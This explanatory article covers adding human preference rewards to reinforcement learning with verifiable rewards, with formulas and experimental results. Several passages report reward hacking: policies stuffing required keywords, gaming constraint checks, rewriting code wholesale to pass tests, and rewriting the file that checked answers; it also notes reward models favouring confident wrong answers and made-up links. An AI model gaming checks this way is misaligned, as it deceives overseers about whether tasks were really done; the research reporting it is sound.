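# Adding human preference feedback to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

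## Two sources of reward for a language model

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, answers a prompt. Something outside the policy scores the answer, and this score is called the reward. An optimizer then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage normally follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers.

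The reward can come from a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is a program that checks a response against a rule, such as a known answer or a unit test. Its score, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, is called a verifiable reward. A reward model is a second model trained on judgements about which of two responses is better. Its score, called a preference reward, estimates how much people would like the response. Training on verifier scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and training on reward-model scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers add preference rewards to verifiable rewards because a program cannot check whether advice is useful or safe to follow.

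Preference training is the older of the two. Researchers had tried it on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries before OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline OpenAI used, which later became standard. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training models after pretraining, introduced the name RLVR. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. The method spread in 2025, after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. It now underlies most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

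### One training step

In each step, the policy writes several responses, called rollouts, to a prompt. They differ because the policy draws each word at random from the probabilities it has computed. A verifier or a reward model scores every rollout, and the training program converts each score into an advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than the baseline for its prompt. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the update as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes the text more likely and a number for how good the text was. A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout and a negative one lowers it. The program repeats this over thousands of batches of prompts or more.

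Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT and Tülu 3, estimates the baseline with an additional network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average score of the rollouts for the same prompt. If the rewards of the group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, a rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

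$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Suppose the policy attempts a math problem four times and the verifier returns 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation gives ±0.87.) If only the first attempt had passed, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the advantages would be +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it, so a clumsy detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

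When all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass-or-fail rewards the standard deviation sets the strength of the update, so the update is strongest when half the attempts pass. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Two popular variants change how GRPO handles the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, and DAPO discards unanimous groups, where it is zero.

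GRPO works with either kind of reward. The original DeepSeekMath run used a trained reward model to score 64 rollouts per question, though that model had learned from rule-checked answers, not from human preferences. A reward model's scores are real numbers that seldom tie, so nearly every prompt produces an update. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also erases the scale of the scores. Rewards of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 yield the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0, so a trivial difference in predicted preference can change the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

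### The verifiable reward

For a math problem the verifier needs a reference answer. If the question is how fast a train travels when it covers 180 kilometres in two hours, the verifier pulls the final number out of the response and compares it with 90. Tülu 3 handled GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in this way. For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output it should produce: a function meant to return the larger of two numbers has to give 7 for the inputs 3 and 7, and −1 for −1 and −4. A program that fails to execute earns 0 in the training setup of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Tülu 3 also had a checking function for each of a list of constraints on the form of an answer. In its notation, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

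$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 10 after pilot runs. The whole collection came to 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics and half constrained instructions. Nobody judges the responses during such training, but somebody, or some model, has to supply the answer key and the tests beforehand.

### The preference reward

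Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with a preference reward in three steps. First, about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine model responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts yielded many more comparisons than prompts. Third, OpenAI ran PPO with the reward model's scores as the reward.

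A typical pair, from the tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, concerns a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new date; the other tells the student to plead a busy schedule. A person picks the first. Such a choice carries no number, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies one by assuming that the probability of preferring one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

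$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair of responses to a prompt $x$ is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $r$ is the score. If the two scores are equal, each response has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower, so minimizing the average loss trains the model to give chosen responses higher scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave the loss unchanged because it depends only on the difference between scores. OpenAI therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average score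 of the contractors' own example answers.

The reward model is itself a language model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took a model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Generative reward models, a later variety, write out their reasoning before they score. In a test with five groups of contractors, reward models trained on four groups predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward models had little room to do better.

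The loss doesn't require the preferences to come from people. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the average ratings determined the preferred response. This is called AI feedback. A reward model trained on it predicts what GPT-4o would prefer, so its predictions are evidence about human preferences only to the extent that GPT-4o's ratings match them.

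### The penalty for leaving the starting model

A policy that chases a score without restraint drifts into text unlike anything the reward model has seen. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning and charge the policy for departing from it. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the copy, the quantity to maximize becomes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

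If the policy has become ten times as likely as the copy to write a response, the penalty for that response is $2.3\beta$. The logarithm of this probability ratio, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is usually called the KL penalty. Zeng and colleagues derive the policy that maximizes expected reward minus this penalty. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. An extra point of reward therefore makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to other responses when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

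In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their crowdworkers' comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the same responses with the other. The two scores moved together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training rated the policy's responses higher than the other did. Part of the later gain therefore came from that model's errors, which the penalty guards against.

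The penalty is also used in RLVR, but there is less agreement about its value. Tülu 3 kept it and observed that policies that moved further from the starting model usually had lower average scores across benchmarks, even though the reward came from a rule. *AgentMath* (2025) followed DAPO in omitting the penalty so that the policy could explore more freely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) recommends it for stability but warns that it cannot make a misleading verifier useful.

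### Coverage, noise, cost and exploitation

| | Verifiable reward | Preference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Prompts with an answer key, tests or a checkable constraint | Any prompt |
| Noise | Right answers in an unexpected form fail; wrong programs pass thin tests | Judges disagree; scores are unreliable on unfamiliar text |
| Cost per score | Usually one run of a short program | One pass through a large network |
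| Typical exploit | Output that passes the check without doing the task | Fluent, confident text that judges like and that is wrong |

The main argument for the preference reward is that it can be used on a wider range of prompts. Contractors classed about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's dataset as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. An open-ended prompt has no single correct answer to check against. In *What is RLVR?*, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable". Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) point out in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* that a reward model needs only the prompt and the response. A developer can therefore train on ordinary user requests without writing an answer key for each.

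A verifier is the less noisy of the two sources, but the rule it uses to check a response can still be wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested common math verifiers on thousands of responses that GPT-4o had labelled right or wrong, with human checks on 1,000 of them. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, for instance when a response gave "180 minutes" and the key had "3 hours". They rejected more correct answers as the policy grew stronger. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and pass incorrect code. Gupta and Joshi review work in which an automated attacker searched for such errors on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. For 28.5% of sampled tasks, it found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests.

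Verifier errors harm training more when the policy can exploit them. If a verifier randomly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct responses and accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong ones, the learning signal is multiplied by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ and still points in the right direction as long as that factor is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a math benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another family, collapsed when 30% were reversed. Systematic errors do more damage. In another experiment from the survey, Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept responses containing the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier.

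This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is computed, without doing what the designers intended. Reward models are also vulnerable to it. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on two human-written answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was detailed and confident but wrong about the number of electors, and the reward models scored it much higher. These models had been trained only on model-written text, which may explain this failure. A deeper problem is that the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. A reward model that fits those choices perfectly will reward made-up links.

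A rule is less expensive to use than a reward model because comparing two strings takes almost no computing and no annotator. When Huang and colleagues added a 1.5-billion-parameter model to re-examine only the answers that the rules had rejected, training took 25.7% longer and average math accuracy rose by 2.3 points. A reward model has to process every rollout, and it has to be trained first. In Tülu 3, training the 8-billion-parameter reward model took nine hours on eight H100 processors, compared with 65 hours on eight for the reinforcement learning run at that size. Collecting the human comparisons costs additional money.

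### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers use preference rewards mostly to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, and in practice the meaning of both depends on the annotators' instructions. OpenAI's guidelines for its final evaluations defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. This included using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. A harmless output was defined as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property, the environment or institutions people depend on. Anthropic largely left the meaning of both words to its crowdworkers' intuition, and collected the two kinds of judgement separately. In ordinary conversations, it asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest response. It also had them try to provoke bad behaviour in other conversations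 and choose the more harmful response.

The two qualities conflict when someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, an example Anthropic gives. A workable plan would meet the request but endanger other people, so protecting them means refusing. The conflict also appeared in the reward models that Bai and colleagues trained. Models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting judgements of the other, but those trained on a mixture of both datasets could reward both useful answers and polite refusals of harmful requests.

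When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, OpenAI's contractors prioritised helpfulness while labelling training data but the other two in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, they still favoured a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. Ouyang and colleagues were wary of training the model to refuse dangerous requests because it might start refusing innocent ones too, a problem now called over-refusal.

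## What verifiable rewards do for helpfulness, and what they leave out

The argument for adding preference feedback to RLVR is that a verifier rewards only the properties it checks, while helpfulness in conversation depends on many others, such as whether a reply is clear, complete and suited to the person who asked. Training on verifiers alone should therefore leave helpfulness undertrained. Experiments mostly support this, but verifier training does make some models better at conversation, and a preference reward can improve a model's mathematics almost as much as a verifier does.

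### Passing the check without answering the request

The gap between what a verifier checks and what a user wants is clearest in ordinary requests with a checkable constraint, such as a recipe that must contain a certain word three times. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through preference training and trained it further with a reward that depended only on such constraints. Its accuracy on IFBench, a benchmark of constraints absent from the training data, rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. But its score fell from 33.5% to 21.3% on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 everyday instructions. One prompt in the style of the training data asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required certain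 keywords. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same pattern in five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Verifier training raised the average share of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of how well responses answered the underlying request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Ratings dropped by 1.3 points even on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraint before training, so harder constraints don't fully explain the loss. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, showed the same weakness. When a prompt required exactly five numbers in an explanation, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check. Three AI judges gave that reply an average of 2.0, compared with 9.3 for the model's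 answer to the same request without the constraint.

A stronger KL penalty does not solve the problem. When Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty enough to restore the smallest model's original quality, its constraint satisfaction improved only from 22.2% to 23.0%. Adding a reward model works better. Pyatkin and colleagues gave extra reward to responses that passed the verifier and scored well with the Tülu 3 reward model, which was trained on AI feedback. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6%, though IFBench accuracy fell back to 30%.

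Another remedy uses no preference judgements. Yoon and colleagues added a reward bonus for passing responses whose probability under the frozen starting model lay between the probabilities of that model's own answers with and without the constraint. Quality stayed at 4.6 and constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6%. A policy's existing helpfulness can therefore be protected without preferences, but because the bonus is based on the starting model's answers, it does little to reward further gains in helpfulness.

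In these experiments the verifier checks something incidental to the request. In mathematics the final answer is most of what the user wants, so rewarding it could plausibly harm conversation less, or even improve it.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Comparing a typical RLVR model with a typical RLHF model cannot show how the rewards alone affect helpfulness, because the models also differ in their training prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied prompts and rewards separately. Most of its runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model not yet trained to hold a conversation. Every run used PPO with the same settings and no KL penalty, and made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts.

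The prompts came from three pools. The math pool held competition problems, and a rule checked the final answer. The web pool held questions from many subjects, mostly scientific, and a small model compared the final answer with a reference. The chat pool held open-ended requests with no reference answers. The preference reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference pairs that people and AI models had curated together. It scored whole responses without access to a reference answer.

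The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 to 2026 editions of AIME, a harder contest. AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard compares the model's responses with those of an early version of GPT-4 on 500 demanding user requests. Another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the responses on both chat benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
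|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half math with verifier, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half web with verifier, half chat with reward model | 77.6 | 11.4 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
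| Half math, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Math with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web with verifier, then chat with reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat with reward model, then math with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat with reward model, then web with verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

The runs perform similarly on mathematics but differ widely on conversation, and neither the reward nor the prompts alone explains the difference. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were math problems, but 12.7 points when they were web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that a competition problem leaves little to judge beyond the answer. The largest gain came from pairing the reward model with chat prompts, which a verifier cannot score,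 so the case for adding preferences to RLVR also supports adding open-ended prompts.

Mixing the two kinds of prompt kept the math gains and most of the chat gains. When half the prompts were math problems, scoring them with the verifier instead of the reward model added 2.4 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on AIME, but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5. The researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. Two runs of the version with one reward model, trained with different random seeds, differed by 2.0 points on MATH500, 1.5 on AIME and 1.5 on AlpacaEval 2. The verifier's advantage in math is therefore about as large as the difference between runs that differed only in their seed, while the loss in chat is much larger.

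Among the 4-billion-parameter runs, training with the verifier first and the preference reward second produced the best mathematics scores. Running the math verifier last cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2, while running the web verifier last barely changed it. The order mattered less on Arena-Hard, where every sequence scored about 80. These runs had two full stages of training, so part of their advantage over the single-stage runs may come from the extra training.

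Using more chat prompts had little effect on mathematics but greatly improved conversation. As the number of prompts rose from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,000, MATH500 scores rose from 76.4 to 78.6 to 79.2, and AlpacaEval 2 scores from 34.8 to 46.4 to 61.2. Training on 1,000 chat prompts with a reward model improved conversation as much as training on 5,000 verifiable prompts with a verifier. The runs with more chat prompts also trained for longer (15, 30 and 60 batches), and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Their intermediate results suggest that training length was responsible, because the 5,000-prompt run scored only 45.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after 40 batches, slightly below the 3,000-prompt run's final score after 30.

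Smaller reward models were nearly as good. Skywork reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters led to AlpacaEval 2 scores of 54.0 and 53.5, below the 61.2 of the 8-billion-parameter version but far above any verifier run. On Arena-Hard, they led to slightly better scores than the larger model. All three were trained on the same preference data, which may matter more than size. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced their reward model with ArmoRM, a weaker one of the same size, the average score across their three chat benchmarks dropped from 35.4 to 14.8.

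### Why verifier training improves conversation at all

Training only on math problems raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9 and more than doubled the Arena-Hard score, as the second row of the table shows. An obvious objection to the argument for preferences is therefore that more verifiable data might produce the remaining gains in helpfulness.

The evidence suggests otherwise. General-Reasoner-4B scores 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Other researchers trained it from the same base model on about 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many as Yin and colleagues used, but they followed their own training recipe, so this is not a controlled comparison. The math run is better evidence of a ceiling, because its AlpacaEval 2 score was 27.2 a third of the way through training, 29.7 at two thirds and 29.9 at the end. The web run's score rose from 31.2 to 35.1 over the last third,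 so it may not have reached its limit.

Much of the early gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. Before training, 25.6% of the base model's Arena-Hard responses hit the 4,096-token limit before they finished. After math training with the verifier, 3.2% did. A model has to finish its answer and state a result to pass a math check, and finishing also improves its responses to almost any other request.

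If this explanation is right, a model that can already converse should gain little from training with a verifier, and two experiments found this. Yin and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Training with the math verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. Bhaskar and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning and trained it for 120 steps on math alone with a verifier. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 26.8 to 25.3 in a version that answered directly, and from 29.7 to 28.5 in one that reasoned first. The same number of steps on chat prompts with a reward model raised the two versions' scores to 46.7 and 52.3.

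Reinforcement learning normally follows supervised fine-tuning, so these Llama results are the better guide to practice. They indicate that training with a math verifier leaves helpfulness roughly unchanged.

### Why a preference reward nearly matches the verifier on mathematics

More surprisingly, the chat run also improved math. It raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for the math run, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics and its reward model had no answer key. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the chat run raised the score from 58.5 to 82.3, and the math run raised it to 82.9. The math run scored slightly higher on AIME.

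Yin and colleagues propose that a strong reward model may have partly learned to recognize correct reasoning. Another possibility is that the base model could already solve most of these problems, and that almost any reinforcement learning makes it do so more reliably. The speed of the gain favours the second explanation, because four batches are too little training to teach much mathematics. In separate runs of that length, MATH500 reached 77.2 with chat prompts and the reward model, and 75.6 with math problems and the verifier.

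Experiments with random rewards suggest the same thing. Gupta and Joshi describe work in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B, a close relative of the models that Yin and colleagues trained. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some have found gains from random rewards in other model families.

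Memorization cannot fully explain the gains, because the chat run also improved on the 2026 AIME, which took place after Qwen3 was released. But the 2026 results fit the idea that training drew out existing ability. With 32 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 36.7% of the problems at least once, compared with 30.0% for the math run and 26.7% for the chat run. The exam has 30 problems, so these gaps amount to two or three problems.

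Yin and colleagues also found that better formatting explained almost none of the gains on MATH500. An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by type of error, and the researchers inspected the formatting errors by hand. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of responses to 20.0% after chat training. But the researchers counted runaway repetition as a reasoning error, so some of that decline may again come from the model learning to stop.

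None of their runs used a random reward, which would have shown how much of the improvement needed a reward model. The near match also depends on which model is trained. In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, the Llama version that reasoned first improved on MATH-500 from 18.8% to 24.7% with math problems and a verifier, but only to 19.4% with chat prompts and a reward model, so a developer who wants better mathematics still has good reason to use a verifier. Training on an even mixture of the two kinds of prompt, each with its own reward, produced scores of 24.0% on MATH-500 and 39.0 on AlpacaEval 2, keeping nearly all of the math gain and about two fifths of the chat gain.

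### Thinking before an open-ended answer

Yin and colleagues worked with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, limited them to single replies, and did not let them reason at length before answering, so their results may not hold for larger models or for ones that do reason at length. The models also had no safety training, and none of the benchmarks measured harmlessness, so the results don't show how a model trained this way would respond to dangerous requests.

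The work of Bhaskar and colleagues fills in the part about thinking. RLVR usually trains a model to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and RLHF usually does not. Their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), combines the reasoning habit of the first with the reward of the second. For a prompt $x$, the policy writes a reasoning trace $z$ and then a response $y$, and training maximizes

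$$\mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The reward model scores only $y$, but the update also changes the probability of $z$.

They drew about 7,500 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and used an earlier Skywork reward model, which they say was trained on human preferences. In most runs, they first taught the format by fine-tuning on about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a simulated reasoning trace. For every thinking model, they trained a counterpart on the same data with the traces removed, so the two models differed only in whether they reasoned before answering.

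The thinking versions did better in conversation. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RLMT scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, while its non-thinking counterpart scored 45.6. On WildBench, which grades responses to 1,024 real user requests against a checklist for each and scores them from −100 to 100, the two models scored 50.4 and 42.0. GPT-4o scored 56.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.2 on WildBench. Prompting a model to think did not produce the same gain. When the researchers prompted the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before answering, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 42.0 to 21.8.

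Reasoning learned from mathematics did not carry over well either. Four open models trained to reason on math scored between −29.8 and 15.8 on WildBench, below all the RLMT models that started with fine-tuning. Some of the four were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 rather than with a verifier, so they are less direct evidence about verifiable rewards than the math-only run described above.

RLMT scores only the final response, not the reasoning trace. When Bhaskar and colleagues had the reward model score both together, the average over their seven benchmarks dropped from 42.1 to 36.4, perhaps because the reward model had never learned to assess traces. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, had more success with a separate judge. GPT-4o turned preference pairs into a checklist for each prompt, and a Qwen model scored the trace against it.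 When GPT-4.1 compared the final responses with those of models trained without checklists, the checklist-trained models' win rate was 8 to 11 percentage points higher than their loss rate.

Training with a preference reward can also make a model worse at following simple instructions that a few lines of code can check, such as not using commas. On IFEval, which tests such instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.6 before any of this training, 72.3 after fine-tuning and 57.1 after RLMT. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response followed such an instruction. By contrast, verifier training in the constraint experiments improved compliance but made the answers worse.

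### Can AI judges measure helpfulness?

Almost every chat score above comes from one language model judging another. If the judge and the reward model favor the same kinds of responses, a policy trained on the reward model will score well with the judge whether or not people find it more helpful.

There is reason to distrust reward models and AI judges. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), both favour longer responses, and rich formatting sways AI judges as well as people. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges favour models from their own family, can prefer an eloquent answer to a more accurate one, and penalize expressions of uncertainty where people do not. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges also favour an authoritative tone, and warns that a policy may learn to exploit such biases when the judge supplies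 the reward.

Training on a reward model changes style. In the main experiment by Yin and colleagues, the median AlpacaEval response had 729 tokens after chat training and about 440 after verifier training. Bhaskar and colleagues found that after RLMT, the share of responses ending with an offer to do more rose by 23 percentage points, and the share containing self-praise, such as "comprehensive", rose by 22. They also deliberately added a flawed bonus for the word "absolutely". After 70 steps, 96% of the thinking model's responses contained the word.

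In one of two tests of the suspicion, Yin and colleagues applied style control to Arena-Hard. This method fits a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's verdicts, with extra terms for response length and markdown features such as headings and lists, and produces a win rate adjusted for those features. The chat run fell from 79.4 to 77.0 and the math verifier run from 64.2 to 62.8, so the gap between them narrowed only from 15.2 to 14.2 points. Length and formatting therefore explain little of the gap, but the adjustment does not cover tone, confidence or flattery.

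They then had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, repeat the comparisons for three of the runs:

| Run | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2 judge | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini judge | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 judge | Arena-Hard, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

With Gemini as the judge, the chat run stayed ahead by much more than the margin of error of about two points, but its lead over the math run shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The choice of judge also determined whether the model beat the early GPT-4 most of the time or lost to it. The ranking of the methods looks dependable, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. Gemini is also an AI judge, so it could share some of the reward model's preferences.

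Only people can rule that out, and there is little human evidence. In a blind test by Bhaskar and colleagues, people ranked responses to 50 WildBench prompts. The 8-billion-parameter RLMT model beat its non-thinking counterpart 62% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 60% of the time, which agrees with the AI judges. The non-thinking counterpart had outscored Llama on WildBench by 33.2 to 16.3, yet people preferred Llama for 30 of the 50 prompts (60%). That margin could be chance, but this is the only comparison in these studies where people checked an AI judge's verdict on ordinary preference training, and they did not confirm it.

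### Human demonstrations as the second signal

A verifier can be paired with human examples instead of human preferences. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish these examples from the policy's responses. The reward is the verifier's score multiplied by $D$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a response came from the examples. A wrong response gets no reward however human it looks, and a correct one gets more if it resembles the examples. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so it can adapt to new patterns in the policy's responses.

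If $\rho$ is how often a feature occurs in the examples and $\pi$ is how often it occurs in the policy's correct responses, the ideal discriminator outputs

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

A feature that is equally common in the examples and the policy's responses scores 0.5, and one that the policy overuses scores less. Damani and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic game in which the policy could cheat by rewriting the file that checked its answer. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the examples, and 10% of them contained the cheat. If a policy cheated in 96% of its passing responses, a discriminator that looked only at cheating would give those responses $0.10/(0.10+0.96)$, or about 0.09, and responses without the cheat about 0.96. In the experiment, fine-tuning on the examples followed by ordinary verifier training led to cheating in more than 96% of responses, whatever the strength of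 the KL penalty. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, and the share of problems actually solved rose from 20% to 60%.

The other two tasks used examples written by people. In the first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repaired faulty Python programs. Training on unit tests alone taught it to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. These rewrites pass the tests, but a programmer has to read a whole new program to find out what changed. With the discriminator, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as much as with the tests alone, and the edits stayed close in size to human ones.

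The second task was story writing, where no program can check the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced the verifier, judging whether each story was better than a human one, so this experiment paired AI feedback with human examples. Training on Gemini's judgments alone produced an ominous tone in more than half the stories, compared with 10% of the human ones. Adding the discriminator kept the stories varied and closer to human writing. Their win rate against human stories, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate from training on Gemini's judgments alone.

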